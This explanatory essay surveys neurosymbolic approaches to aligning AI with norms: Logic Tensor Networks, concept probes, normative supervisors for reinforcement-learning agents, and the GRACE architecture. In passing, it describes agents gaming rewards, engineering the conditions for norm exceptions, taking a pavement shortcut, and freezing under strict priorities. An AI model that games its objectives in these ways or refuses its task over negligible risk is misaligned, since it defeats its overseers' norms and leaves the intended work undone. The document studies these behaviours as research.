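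But an exception separates concepts only if the training data include cases in which it matters, and these tend to be rare. Suppose the emergency scenes never include a red light and a pedestrian together. The network can then interpret that combination in any of three ways, and the number of readings that fit the training data rises from four to six. In two of those six, the ambulance drives at the pedestrian. If the emergency scenes contain no pedestrians at all, nine readings fit, and five are dangerous. Real recordings could easily have this gap, since pedestrians usually get out of an ambulance's way and nobody would put them in front of one to collect data.

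Simulation can fill such gaps. The generator for SDD-OIA selects a decision, then a combination of concepts that leads to it, and then renders the scene, so a developer can generate as many emergencies with pedestrians as necessary. These experiments do not test whether concepts learned from rendered streets carry over to real camera images. Where neither recordings nor simulations are adequate, Marconato and colleagues recommend spending the annotation budget on the distinctions with the highest stakes. For a car that may later have to follow an emergency rule, this means labelling pedestrians before anyone adds that exception.

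## Does a shared representational space keep symbols and percepts aligned?

The remedies above keep the basic arrangement, in which a network produces concepts and a separate rule takes them over. Some researchers would rather remove the handover. They represent symbols as vectors, or as functions of vectors, in the space where the network encodes what it perceives, so that nothing needs translating. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment*, draw the connection as a chain:

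external entities ⇔ internal representations ⇔ symbols

Influence runs both ways along each link. The symbol "pedestrian" is correctly grounded only if both links hold, and a shared space directly concerns only the right-hand link. Researchers have built such spaces by composing vectors from formulas, by turning each predicate into a network, and by looking for symbols inside an already trained network.

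### A norm as a sum of vectors

Adding the vectors for "red light" and "stop" is not enough to store a norm, because "if red light, then stop" and "if stop, then red light" would have the same sum. Smolensky (2012), in *Symbolic functions from neural computation*, solves this by giving every part of a structure a role. The part is the filler, filler and role each have a vector, and the whole structure is

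Σ filler ⊗ role

where ⊗ is the tensor product, a table of every entry of one vector multiplied by every entry of the other.

Suppose the vector for "red light" is (1, 0) and the vector for "stop" is (0, 1), while the role of condition is (1, 1) and the role of requirement is (1, −1). Then red light ⊗ condition + stop ⊗ requirement is a table with the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The reversed norm has the same rows in the opposite order, so it remains distinct. Multiplying the original table by (½, ½) recovers its condition, (1, 0), which is the vector for "red light". This works whenever the filler vectors, here "red light" and "stop", are linearly independent and the role vectors are too. Smolensky also proves that a single linear transformation can carry out a whole class of operations on such structures without manipulating symbols step by step.

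The tables grow quickly for nested structures, because the number of role dimensions at least doubles with each level of nesting. This makes exceptions to exceptions awkward to represent. A network's output may also fall between the vectors of two valid structures, so Smolensky adds a process that pulls it towards one of them.

Smolensky, who was modelling the human mind, calls the vector level an "interlingua" between symbols and neurons. This level preserves the structure of a norm, but (1, 0) stands for a red light only because someone assigned it that meaning. If the designer swapped the vectors for "red light" and "pedestrian", every theorem would still hold. *A tensor network formalism for neuro-symbolic AI* puts neural, probabilistic and logical models into one similar notation, and the same limit applies. For example, the table for "pedestrian or red light" has the rows (0, 1) and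 (1, 1), and swapping the two concepts leaves it unchanged.

*A tensor network formalism for neuro-symbolic AI* (2026) applies its formalism in a family of models called Hybrid Logic Networks, which combine logical and probabilistic knowledge. Combining these is a different problem from grounding.

### Logic Tensor Networks

Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2016), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, put perception inside the logic itself. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, later extended the framework to tasks from classification and clustering to answering queries. Its parts work as follows:

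- A constant, such as one dashcam image, is a vector of features.
- A predicate, such as "pedestrian", is a network that takes the vector and returns a degree of truth between 0 and 1.
- The connectives are arithmetic on these degrees, as in fuzzy logic, where statements can be partly true. In the usual product version, "not a" is 1 − a, "a and b" is ab, "a or b" is a + b − ab, and "a implies b" is 1 − a + ab.
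- "For all" and "there exists" are kinds of average over the available examples.
- Training adjusts the weights of all the predicates to make the formulas, taken together, as true as possible.

With a red light at 0.9 and a pedestrian at 0.2, Logic Tensor Networks give "red light or pedestrian" a value of 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.18 = 0.92, the same number DeepProbLog gave. The two methods always agree on such formulas if each concept occurs only once and the concepts are independent. But Logic Tensor Networks don't have to sum over every combination of concepts, and they accept any formula of first-order logic. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017) describes them as a continuous form of abduction, in which the rules are given and training is a search for facts that would make them true.

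The averages matter for norms. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026), whose examples include loan applications, gives the usual formula for "for all":

1 − ((1/n) Σ (1 − uᵢ)ˢ)^(1/s)

where uᵢ is the truth of the statement for example i, and s, which is at least 1, controls strictness. Suppose a car stops for pedestrians in 999 scenes and drives on in one. The norm "always stop for pedestrians" is then 0.999 true at s = 1 and 0.968 true at s = 2. In ordinary logic it is false.

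### What the fuzzy reading costs

The product version of implication, named after Hans Reichenbach, gives odd results when a concept occurs twice. "If there is a pedestrian, there is a pedestrian" should be true whatever the image shows, but if the network gives "pedestrian" a value of 0.5, the formula comes to 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 instead of 1.

This also affects training. The slope of 1 − p + p² is 2p − 1, so maximising satisfaction pushes a value of 0.6 up and a value of 0.4 down. The network therefore becomes more confident in whichever answer it already scored higher, even though the formula contains no information about the street.

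*Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) lists several alternatives, most of which avoid the problem:

| Implication | Formula for "a implies c" | "p implies p" at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | 1 − a + ac | 0.75 |
| Kleene-Dienes | max(1 − a, c) | 0.5 |
| Łukasiewicz | min(1 − a + c, 1) | 1 |
| Gödel | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c | 1 |
| Goguen | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c/a | 1 |

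But good logical behaviour does not ensure good training. In experiments with handwritten digits, *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020) found that the Gödel and Goguen versions did worse than training without the rules. Łukasiewicz did better, and a modified Reichenbach implication did best.

The same experiments suggested that much of the useful learning came from lowering the truth value of a rule's "if" part when its "then" part was false. This is sound reasoning for digits but can go wrong for norms. Suppose the rule is "if pedestrian, then stop", and the training data include a driver who illegally drove past a pedestrian. Because "stop" is false, lowering the truth value of "pedestrian" makes the formula truer, so the network learns that no pedestrian was there. It has treated the norm as a description of what drivers do. Semantic loss and DeepProbLog have the same problem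 with a rule in this form, because it contains no deontic operator.

Marconato and colleagues explain that the trained system makes a decision by taking the most probable combination of concepts and then choosing the label that best satisfies the rule. In effect, it rounds the concepts before applying the rule, as abductive learning does.

### Reading symbols off a trained network

A developer can also look for symbols in a network trained without them. Each image produces a list of numbers in a given layer, which can be treated as a point in space. The developer collects images with and without a concept and trains a linear probe, a classifier that separates the two groups of points with a flat boundary. The direction perpendicular to this boundary, pointing toward the images with the concept, is the concept activation vector. The further an image's point lies in that direction, the more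 strongly the probe indicates the concept.

The published version of *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* uses such probes as predicates in a Logic Tensor Network. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez started with GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They trained probes for stripes, dots, zigzags and equids (the horse family), using 150 images of each concept and as many counterexamples. They could then ask how true the following formula was of the network:

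for all x: equid(x) ∧ stripe(x) → zebra(x)

The definition of a zebra as a striped equid, which is close to Harnad's "horse with stripes", had a truth value of 0.98 in the network over 3,000 ImageNet images. This definition was too broad. When shown a quagga, an extinct animal with a brown striped coat, the network detected an equid and stripes and classified it as a zebra. To change this, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez added a probe for black-and-white objects and a rule that striped equids that are not black and white are not zebras. Five iterations of retraining raised the rule's truth value from 0.09 to 0.94. For the quagga, the truth value of "zebra" was then 0.08, while that of "equid and striped" was still 0.97.

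That last figure matters because the network could also have satisfied the new rule by no longer detecting stripes on the quagga. On this image, at least, it changed the conclusion and kept the percepts. But the result covers one network and essentially one animal, and the article gives no figures for how well the retrained network recognised ordinary zebras, some of which look orange at sunset. The 0.98 is also hard to interpret without knowing what the 3,000 images showed, since an implication is true for every image that doesn't meet its "if" condition. If only 100 of the images had shown striped equids, and the network had rejected 60 of those, a plain average would still have been 0.98.

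The fairness constraint comes from a separate 2021 experiment that did not use the image network. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez first used SHAP, a method for estimating how much each input contributes to a prediction, to look for unequal treatment by gender. They then sorted men and women into risk classes and added a rule that, within each class, the system should predict that women will default on credit if and only if it predicts that men will. They report that the system met fairness metrics and still matched the best existing classifiers on three datasets, covering income, credit risk and recidivism, but the article gives no figures for this either.

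The effect of this kind of constraint depends on the choice of operators. With the product version, if both groups have a predicted default of 0.5, "if and only if" has a truth value of only 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56. If one group is at 0.9 and the other at 1, the truth value is 0.9. Confident, slightly unequal predictions would then score better in training than uncertain, equal ones. Łukasiewicz operators avoid this because they make the equivalence fully true whenever the two values are equal. Averaging over a class is also limited, because two groups can default equally often on average while particular people in them are treated very differently.

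### Querying, revising and retraining

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez propose to repeat these steps as a method of alignment, which they call the neurosymbolic cycle:

1. Train the network on data, with or without initial rules.
2. Query it with logical formulas to find out how its concepts are related.
3. Have a user or domain expert decide which of these relations are unacceptable, and write rules to change them.
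4. Retrain the network with the new rules, save the result, and query it again.

The user decides when to stop. Proponents of this approach contrast it with training a very large model and then correcting it through human ratings, which they consider unsustainable, partly because of the burden it places on people who rate harmful material. Formulas are also less ambiguous than instructions in ordinary language, and their degree of truth can be compared from one round to the next.

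They also expect the cycle to reduce reasoning shortcuts. For the dashcam car, whether it did would depend on what the user asked. If the user asked whether the car stops exactly when its "pedestrian" or "red light" output is on, the answer would be reassuring even if the car reported every pedestrian as a red light. To find the fault, the user would have to collect images of pedestrians, train a probe on them, and compare the probe's output with the network's own. That takes labelled examples, so in this respect the cycle is a form of concept supervision.

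A shared representational space does have one advantage over adding labels blindly. A network that gives the same output for pedestrians and red lights may still represent them differently in an earlier layer. A probe could find the distinction there, and the developer could attach the symbol "pedestrian" to it without training a new extractor. However, a successful probe only shows that the layer contains this information, not that the network uses it to decide whether to stop. The developer also has to recheck the probe after each round of retraining, which can change the layer it reads.

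### Can symbols and percepts correct each other?

Silver and Mitchell give a more general reason to expect a shared space to help. They distinguish the neural activity that encodes a symbol (the "symrep") from the activity that encodes the concept it refers to (the "conrep"). Reading the word "peach" produces both, and seeing a peach produces the conrep and perhaps the symrep. Brain scans give some support for the distinction. Researchers can decode a written word's length from brain activity 100 to 150 milliseconds after the word appears, but its full meaning only after about 400 milliseconds.

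Silver and Mitchell hypothesize that symbolic and perceptual encodings can activate each other, and that they constrain each other during learning and reasoning. A person asked how many marbles two and three make might picture the combined set or recall that 2 + 3 = 5. If the answers differ, Silver and Mitchell suggest that a further process could detect and repair the disagreement.

They tested part of this idea on networks that did arithmetic with noisy images of handwritten digits. Networks that also had to output the value of each digit did better than networks that output only the result. The best code for the digits was a "thermometer", which writes 5 as a row of five ones and so captures the order of the numbers. It helped even with combinations of digits not in the training data. A designer could encode the distance to a pedestrian in the same way, so that "closer than 3 metres" includes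 "closer than 6 metres".

But the extra task required the correct value of every digit, so this is again evidence for concept supervision. Two encodings can correct each other only if they can differ. If the car learns the symbol "red light" entirely from its own percepts and the label "stop", the symbol and the percept will match even when both are wrong. A map that showed no traffic light at the junction would be a more useful check, because it does not depend on the camera.

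### What a common space leaves open

The formula for "or" in Logic Tensor Networks, a + b − ab, gives the same value when a and b change places, so joint training cannot correct a network that has swapped "pedestrian" and "red light". Logic Tensor Networks also learned shortcuts in the digit-addition test described earlier. Marconato and colleagues note that researchers have found shortcuts in SatNet too. SatNet removes the boundary between the layers about as fully as possible, because it performs both perception and reasoning entirely in the embedding space, the space of the network's internal vectors.

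Graded values also cause concept leakage, in which a concept carries information that its name does not suggest. Suppose a lender's network predicts "low income" as 0.81 for women and 0.84 for men with the same earnings. A reader would see only a reasonable estimate of income, but a later component that learns from these numbers could recover the applicant's gender. Rounding to yes or no would remove this signal, but it would also remove the uncertainty that a careful decision needs. Concept vectors can pick up unintended information too. If most of the pedestrians in a set of 150 photographs are on marked crossings, a direction that responds to painted stripes may separate these photographs from the counterexamples just as well as one that responds to people.

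Alignment is harder when the network learns the rules along with the concepts. Marconato and colleagues describe joint reasoning shortcuts, in which a system predicts the right labels even though its concepts, its learned rule or both are wrong. Suppose a system has to say whether the sum of two digits is odd, and its training data include every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. If it represents odd digits as 1 and even digits as 0, it can subtract the second of these values from the first and get every training example right, but it will output −1 on the missing kind of pair. Even if supervision makes the concepts accurate, the system may still learn the wrong rule.

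The best argument for shared spaces now comes from large pretrained models. Marconato and colleagues consider it plausible that a model trained to match huge numbers of images with captions has had to separate elementary concepts such as colour and shape. Such training would amount to concept supervision and training on many tasks at once. The prototype method described earlier, which can reduce the number of shortcuts, also works within a learned space. But Marconato and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Stein and colleagues in which language models wrote both the concepts and a program to solve a task. The programs achieved high accuracy even though some of the symbols were poorly grounded.

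*Temporal Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) adds reasoning about time to Logic Tensor Networks, and *sLTN* (2026) proposes a structural variant. Of the recent applications, *Compliance-Aware Predictive Process Monitoring* (2026) is among the closest to norms. It trains a classifier on records of business processes and the rules those processes should follow. Its constants include activity labels and other recorded values, so many of its symbols have a fixed meaning before training, unlike those of a network that has to find pedestrians in a camera image.

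## What does keeping the norms in a separate module solve?

The other broad remedy is to keep the norms outside the network. In a modular pipeline, perception turns the current situation into a list of facts, a symbolic module derives what is permitted, and a learned component chooses the best permitted action. When the law changes, someone can edit the relevant rule in the module instead of having to find it in a vector space.

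Researchers developed many of these designs for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. What it learns is a policy, a function that chooses an action in each state of its environment. A common method is to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. To apply norms, the designer adds a labelling function

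L: S → 2^AP

where S is the set of states, AP is a set of atomic propositions, and 2^AP contains every possible selection from AP. For each state, L gives the propositions that are true in it, such as "on the road" or "speeding". It does the work of the concept extractor.

### A filter in front of the policy

A normative supervisor is a symbolic module that judges or restricts what a learning agent does. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) adds one to an agent that had already learned to play the arcade game Pac-Man. Pac-Man moves through a maze, eating food pellets and avoiding ghosts. For a while after eating a special pellet, he can also eat the ghosts, for 200 points each. The researchers made the game "vegan" by forbidding Pac-Man to eat ghosts.

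At every step, the supervisor receives the state and the possible moves: north, south, east, west and stop. A theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic works out which moves the norms forbid, and the agent chooses the best remaining move.

The norm is about eating, but Pac-Man can only move, so constitutive rules have to connect the two. Moving north counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is edible and no more than one step from the cell to the north. Suppose Pac-Man is at (2, 3) and an edible ghost is at (2, 4). Moving north would put him on the ghost's cell, and if he stopped, the ghost would still be one step away. The supervisor therefore blocks both actions and leaves south, east and west, which all end two steps from the ghost. The rule includes a one-step margin because the ghost's next move is unknown.

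If every move breaks a norm, the supervisor picks the move with the highest score, which is the number of norms the move complies with minus the number it violates. This score gives all norms the same weight, so a car that used it would treat illegal parking and hitting a pedestrian as equally bad.

Neufeld and colleagues kept the norms out of training because otherwise even a small change to them would require retraining the policy from scratch. They also tested a "vegetarian" game in which Pac-Man may eat only one of the two kinds of ghost. The agent complied fully after they used the supervisor's event log to find further norms and added them.

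A supervisor in this position works like a shield, which in safe reinforcement learning blocks actions that might violate a safety constraint. Some shields also account for how probable a violation is.

Alcaraz points out two weaknesses of such filters. First, they do not look far enough ahead. A driverless taxi may turn into a narrow street that ends at a roadblock, where it can only stop on the road or drive onto the pavement, both of which are forbidden. The filter allows the turn because the turn itself breaks no norm. Second, once no legal action is left, the agent has to choose an illegal one without having learned what further violations each choice would lead to.

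A related problem is that the policy's estimates do not account for the filter. If Pac-Man learned to play under the ordinary rules, his Q-values still include 200 points for each edible ghost. He may chase one across the maze before the supervisor stops him one step short.

### Norms from several stakeholders

Jiminy, an architecture that Alcaraz describes and builds on, lets several parties contribute norms. In a smart home, these might be the family, the manufacturer and the legal system. People cannot debate every decision in real time, so Jiminy represents each party by an avatar, a set of inference rules that models its views. It resolves conflicts in up to three stages:

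1. It builds a graph of the avatars' arguments and checks whether the attacks between them already settle the matter.
2. If they do not, it combines the parties' norms and expertise and reasons from the combined set.
3. If that also fails, it applies context-dependent rules about whose view takes precedence.

This procedure, unlike a vote, lets one party's knowledge change the result for everyone. When the taxi stops beside a car park, for example, the police avatar's point about the car park defeats the taxi company's exception, even if most other parties had accepted the exception.

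Alcaraz sees several obstacles to using Jiminy with a learning agent. Jiminy requires heavy computation while the agent is running. It also stores every party's reasoning in the device, where others could read it or tamper with it, so a manufacturer might prefer to disclose as little as possible. And because Jiminy evaluates actions before the agent takes them, it cannot learn from their consequences.

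### Learning to expect violations

An agent can learn to look ahead if it is trained with the supervisor. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) used the theorem prover's conclusions to decide when to punish the agent. Neufeld treated avoiding violations and doing the task as separate objectives, and reports that the method worked regardless of the size of the punishment.

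Alcaraz's π-NoCCHIO combines a similar agent with a judge derived from Jiminy. After each action, the judge goes through the following steps for every norm:

1. It extracts facts from the new state.
2. Each avatar uses its constitutive rules to turn these facts into arguments.
3. The judge merges the arguments into one graph and computes the grounded extension, which shows whether the norm stands or an exception defeats it.
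4. It returns −1 if the norm stands and the agent has not complied with it, and 0 otherwise.

The agent learns two values for each action. Q_R is the expected reward, and Q_V is the negative of the expected number of violations. The agent chooses lexicographically, first keeping the actions with the highest Q_V and then taking the one among them with the highest Q_R.

In Alcaraz's example, a taxi has to pick up a customer in a city where the speed limit is 50 km/h. There is a parking spot nearby, so the taxi is not allowed to stop on the road.

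| Action | Q_R | Q_V |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | −1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

The taxi drives on at 50 km/h. If the designer had instead subtracted a penalty from the reward for each violation, stopping on the road would have been the best choice for any penalty below 40 points. A larger penalty solves the problem here, but no fixed penalty is always large enough if the possible reward has no limit.

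Because Q_V also includes later violations, the taxi could learn to avoid the street with the roadblock. After being trapped there a few times, the taxi would have a Q_V approaching −1 for the turn and would prefer any route with no expected violation.

This strict priority can also paralyse an agent. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, warn that where some risk of violating an important norm is unavoidable, the agent may ignore its task and all lesser norms to reduce that risk slightly. For example, the taxi would never leave the depot if every trip carried a one-in-a-million risk of hitting somebody and staying there carried none.

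Alcaraz offers a tolerance, δ, to relax the ordering. Suppose action a has an expected reward of 10 and no expected violations, action b has 20 and one violation, and action c has 15 and 0.2 violations. The strict agent chooses a. With δ = 0.3, the agent treats a and c as equally compliant and chooses c for its higher reward. But somebody has to set δ, and tolerating 0.3 expected violations of a parking rule is quite different from tolerating 0.3 of a rule that protects pedestrians.

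### The taxi experiments

Alcaraz tested π-NoCCHIO on a taxi in a 10 × 10 grid of road, pavement and wall. The taxi earned 100 points for picking up a passenger and delivering them to a building, and lost one point for each slow step and half a point for each fast one. Three norms prohibited it from driving on the pavement, exceeding the speed limit and stopping on the road. The last two had exceptions that depended on the time of day and on whether there was parking nearby. The taxi could pick up one passenger on the road or, for a 5-point penalty, another at a parking spot.

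After two million training steps, which took about ten minutes on a laptop processor, the agent had learned to avoid violations. Its final policy earned 77 of the 79 points possible without a violation. It lost the other two because its information about the time was too coarse to show when morning was about to end, so it stepped back instead of picking up the passenger.

In a second version, the taxi lost no points for time until it had a passenger, and it received a bonus for the pick-up. It then earned the maximum of 140.5 points without any violations. In a third version, a simulated human operator sometimes reinstated the speed limit when an exception would have lifted it, and the agent learned to obey. A fourth version had a short cut across the pavement. The strict agent did not take it, but an agent allowed one violation did, committing that violation and gaining reward.

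These results show that the parts work together on a small problem. Alcaraz compared only the strict and tolerant versions of the architecture, so the tests do not show whether the architecture does better than a simple penalty. The environment also supplied exact facts. Another risk is norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to create the conditions for an exception instead of complying with the norm.

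π-NoCCHIO is less modular in use than in training. Once the agent has learned its Q-values, the developer can remove the avatars, which protects the stakeholders' privacy, and reconnect them if investigators need to examine an accident. But the agent then acts on learned values alone. An operator can still switch a norm on or off if the agent trained with that switch. Adding a new norm requires further training, because the agent has no estimate of what would violate it.

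### GRACE: reasons instead of a complete rulebook

Jahn and colleagues argue against compressing goals and norms into one policy, which they call the flattening problem. An agent faces several kinds of "ought", including instrumental, moral and legal ones, and they doubt that a single optimisation target can adequately represent them all. They expect four problems with a single policy: nobody can see the grounds for its decisions, its implicit norms tend to fail in unfamiliar situations, the people affected have no specific point at which to challenge it, and a safety check has to cover the whole policy.

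Their alternative, GRACE (Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt), divides each decision into three steps:

permitted types of action = Moral Module(observation)

proposed action = Decision-Making Module(permitted types, observation)

action taken = Guard(proposed action, permitted types, observation)

The Moral Module reasons with explicit symbols. The Decision-Making Module pursues the agent's goals and can contain almost any agent, including a language model. The Guard checks the Decision-Making Module's proposal. If the proposal does not fit a permitted type, the Guard blocks it and can request another.

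GRACE takes its logic from the philosopher John Horty, who treats reasons as prioritised defaults. A default links a fact to an action that the fact speaks for. It prevails unless a default with higher priority supports something incompatible. In the version that Jahn and colleagues use, a theory of reasons has three parts,

⟨R, D, <⟩

where R is the set of possible reasons, D is the set of defaults, and < says which defaults outrank which others. The defaults contain variables, as in "if X is sensitive information, protect X". In a given situation, the module fills in the variables and keeps the defaults whose conditions hold.

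This works much like the ranked rules for the ambulance, but the theory does not have to be complete from the start. A Moral Advisor, which could be a person, an expert committee or another system, watches the agent. When the agent acts wrongly, the advisor explains what it should have done and why, and the Moral Module turns that reason into a new default.

The permitted types also have to connect with what the agent can physically do. Jahn and colleagues call its smallest steps, such as producing the next piece of text or dialling a number, primitive actions. A macro action is a whole sequence of primitive actions and the states they lead to, such as an emergency call from dialling to hanging up. A macro action type, such as "report the risk of harm", is a logical formula that is true of some of these sequences and false of others. The Guard has to establish that

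a ⊨ₛ φ

which means that primitive action a, taken in state s, accords with a permitted type φ. In a predictable environment, this check may be exact. Elsewhere it may only be an estimate, since whether dialling a number amounts to reporting a risk depends on whether anyone answers.

### The therapy example

Jahn and colleagues illustrate the design with an imaginary AI therapist that starts with two defaults:

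- δ₁: If X is sensitive information, protect X.
- δ₂: If the patient expresses wish X, follow X.

δ₂ has priority over δ₁. A patient writes, "I'm going to the park and will hurt myself." The patient's location is sensitive, so δ₁ applies. The patient has not asked for anything, so δ₂ does not. The only permitted type is to protect the location. This prevents the therapist from sending help, and it does nothing.

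The advisor objects that the therapist should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. The Moral Module therefore adds a third default:

- δ₃: If harm X is foreseeable, report the risk of X.

The new default, δ₃, receives priority over every default that applied in the criticised case. Only δ₁ applied, so δ₃ now outranks δ₁, but the module has no information about how δ₃ ranks against δ₂.

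The patient then sends the same message with a request not to intervene. All three defaults apply. Reporting the risk discloses the location, but δ₃ outranks δ₁, so reporting overrides privacy. Reporting also conflicts with the patient's wish, and no priority settles this conflict, so the Moral Module permits either reporting the risk or respecting the wish.

The Decision-Making Module now has to choose whether to report. It can estimate how likely the patient is to go through with the plan and whether an intervention would succeed. If it decides to report and proposes to call a number, the Guard can still reject the call when the number does not belong to an emergency service.

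Jahn and colleagues see this freedom as a strength, because a neural component can take into account circumstances that no rule covers. But it also means that GRACE does not separate norms from goals on the hardest question in the example, which is whether a patient's wish outweighs a danger to the patient. That is a moral question, and the component that pursues therapeutic goals decides it.

Further feedback from the advisor could rank δ₃ above δ₂. But δ₃ covers every foreseeable harm, so the therapist would have to report a patient who was likely to start smoking again, even if the patient asked it not to. To avoid this, someone would have to split δ₃ into one default for danger to life and others for lesser harms, and the system would have to tell from what patients write which kind of harm is likely.

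The example illustrates how the design is meant to work but doesn't show how well it performs. Jahn and colleagues mention two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, and leave evaluating a full implementation to later work. They plan to measure how much the moral guidance reduces performance and adds to computing time, how reliably the agent follows its norms, and how well the system learns from real human overseers.

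### The case for a single policy

GRACE's first response to the patient also counts against written norms. Protecting sensitive information is a reasonable default, but it kept the therapist silent when a patient announced self-harm. A model trained on many therapy conversations might well have reacted properly without anyone writing δ₃. Jahn and colleagues themselves consider a complete set of rules for therapy infeasible. They propose adding reasons case by case, so some failures have to happen before the advisor can correct them.

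Interfaces are also laborious to build. The vegan norm is one sentence long, but Pac-Man's supervisor needed a separate notion of "in range" for each of his five moves, and rules for when a move counts as eating. Alcaraz acknowledges that users often have to write norms by hand and that exceptions are even harder to specify. He proposes an algorithm, ARIA, that learns the exceptions from records of behaviour, but somebody still has to supply the norms.

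A single policy avoids this work, since its developers can teach it through rewards or examples. According to *AMULED*, a paper on moral uncertainty and language models, researchers have long used reinforcement learning to teach ethical behaviour, but struggle to design the rewards and to reconcile conflicting moral principles. Jahn and colleagues cite the Delphi experiment, in which a model trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgements predicted such judgements accurately but had systematic biases. Combining the model with symbolic moral reasoning made it more consistent and robust, which is some evidence for a hybrid, though not for GRACE in particular.

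In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) respond to a claim by Abel and colleagues that standard reinforcement learning can resolve ethical dilemmas. They argue that a single numerical reward cannot express some common goals and that, even where it can, the right numbers are hard to find. Their example is a care robot that should serve breakfast after the shower on most days, remind its owner to take medication after breakfast except on fasting days, and let her linger over her coffee. Makarova and Abbas keep the reward for the robot's tasks and state the norms as a logical constraint. Their algorithm then searches for the policy that earns the most reward while satisfying the constraint, though it may find only a local optimum.

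Written norms and a single policy are therefore compatible. In their 2026 paper, Neufeld and colleagues describe each violation by a formula. For the duty to stop at a red light it would be

◇(red light ∧ ¬stop)

where ◇ means "at some point". During training, a simple state machine tracks the agent's behaviour and subtracts a punishment when the formula becomes true. The method punishes violations instead of rewarding compliance because an agent can comply with a norm even when the norm does not apply, and might prolong its task to collect the rewards. Neufeld and colleagues report that deep networks trained in this way learned to follow difficult norms in Pac-Man, in an environment too complex for methods that store a value for every state and action. People can read the norms in such a system, but they cannot change its behaviour by editing them, because the network has to learn the new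 version.

### Where the grounding problem goes

How easily people can revise a norm depends on where it is when the system is in use.

| Design | What applies the norms in use | How to add a norm |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor of 2021 | A theorem prover that checks every move | Edit the rules |
| Jiminy | The avatars and their arguments | Edit an avatar |
| π-NoCCHIO | Learned estimates of violations | Edit an avatar and train again |
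| GRACE | The Moral Module and the Guard | Add a default or change a priority |
| Deep policy with punishments | The weights of a network | Write a formula and train again |

A separate module also makes some errors easier to locate. When GRACE's advisor objects to an action, the Moral Module checks whether that action was among the permitted types. If it was, the set of permitted types was wrong. If not, the Decision-Making Module chose badly and the Guard failed to stop it. An engineer with only a single trained policy cannot make this distinction.

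The same procedure works less well when the facts are wrong. Suppose the patient mentions the plan in veiled language, and the module does not recognise a foreseeable harm. Then δ₃ does not apply and δ₁ still protects the patient's location, so the therapist stays silent and the Guard confirms that this is permitted. The fault is in how the module read the message, and adding another default would not help because the theory already contains the right one.

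These designs largely assume that such misreadings do not happen. Pac-Man's supervisor receives the exact positions of the ghosts, and Alcaraz's taxi receives its own coordinates. Neufeld and colleagues (2026) concede that taking the labelling function as given would be a strong assumption in many real-world problems. They suggest that another technique, such as object detection, could supply the labels, and defend the assumption because it lets researchers study compliance separately from perception. This division is sensible, but success in these tests is little evidence of how a system would perform if it had to extract facts from camera images.

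Where the designer uses the labels also determines how much damage a wrong one does. Suppose an ambulance's network reports pedestrians as red lights. A supervisor that checks each action would let the ambulance drive at a pedestrian in an emergency, but only until someone repaired the network. If the same labels went to the judge in π-NoCCHIO, the judge would return 0 for driving at pedestrians throughout training. The agent would learn that this is not a violation, and repairing the network afterwards would not correct its Q-values.

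Separate modules offer some protection against reasoning shortcuts, which arise when a network learns its concepts from decisions. If the developer trains an object detector on images with labelled pedestrians and red lights, the norms don't affect what it learns and so can't lead it to confuse the two. But the developer must then annotate the concepts, which training on decisions was supposed to avoid. The detector can still make ordinary mistakes, and each new norm may require a concept it wasn't trained to recognize.

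## What follows from a strict norm when perception is uncertain?

Detections can be uncertain even when the detector's concepts are correctly grounded. If someone is half hidden behind a parked van, the detector may output "pedestrian, 0.4", and some step between the network and the rule has to turn that number into a decision.

### What a threshold hides

Treating a fact as true whenever its probability passes a threshold can mislead, even when every probability is high. Suppose a driverless car must move right if an emergency vehicle is approaching from behind, its siren is on, and the space on the right is free. The network gives each condition a probability of 0.9, so all three pass the threshold and the rule engine concludes that the car must move right. But if the conditions are independent, the probability that all three hold is only 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. The engine passes on its conclusion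 without this probability, and the next rule treats the conclusion as certain.

If the conditions are not independent, the probability can be anywhere from 0.7, when the three errors never coincide, to 0.9, when they always do. A stricter threshold helps only while there are few conditions. At 0.99, the probability that all conditions hold is 0.97 for three independent conditions but 0.37 for a hundred. David Makinson, who later co-developed input/output logic, described the same difficulty in 1965. An author who has checked every statement in a book has good reason to believe each one, but she has equally good reason, from experience, to believe that at least one is false.

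### Does a duty depend on the facts or on the evidence?

Suppose the car stays in its lane because there might be a cyclist on the right, and there turns out to be none. Whether the car broke the norm depends on whether the duty to move right follows from the facts or from the evidence available at the time. How to act on a probable duty is a separate question. Finding the likeliest facts and doing what the norm requires given those facts can go badly wrong.

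*Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) discusses a puzzle in which floodwater threatens ten miners, who are either all in shaft A or all in shaft B. The rescuers don't know which, and they have enough sandbags to block only one shaft.

| Action | Miners in A | Miners in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | All saved | All drown |
| Block B | All drown | All saved |
| Block neither | One drowns | One drowns |

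The rescuers ought to block neither shaft. Yet it seems true that if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and that if the miners are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. Since the miners are in one or the other, it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts. The input/output operator out₂ makes this inference. The inference was harmless for "red light or pedestrian", where stopping was right either way, but here it produces an obligation to risk ten lives.

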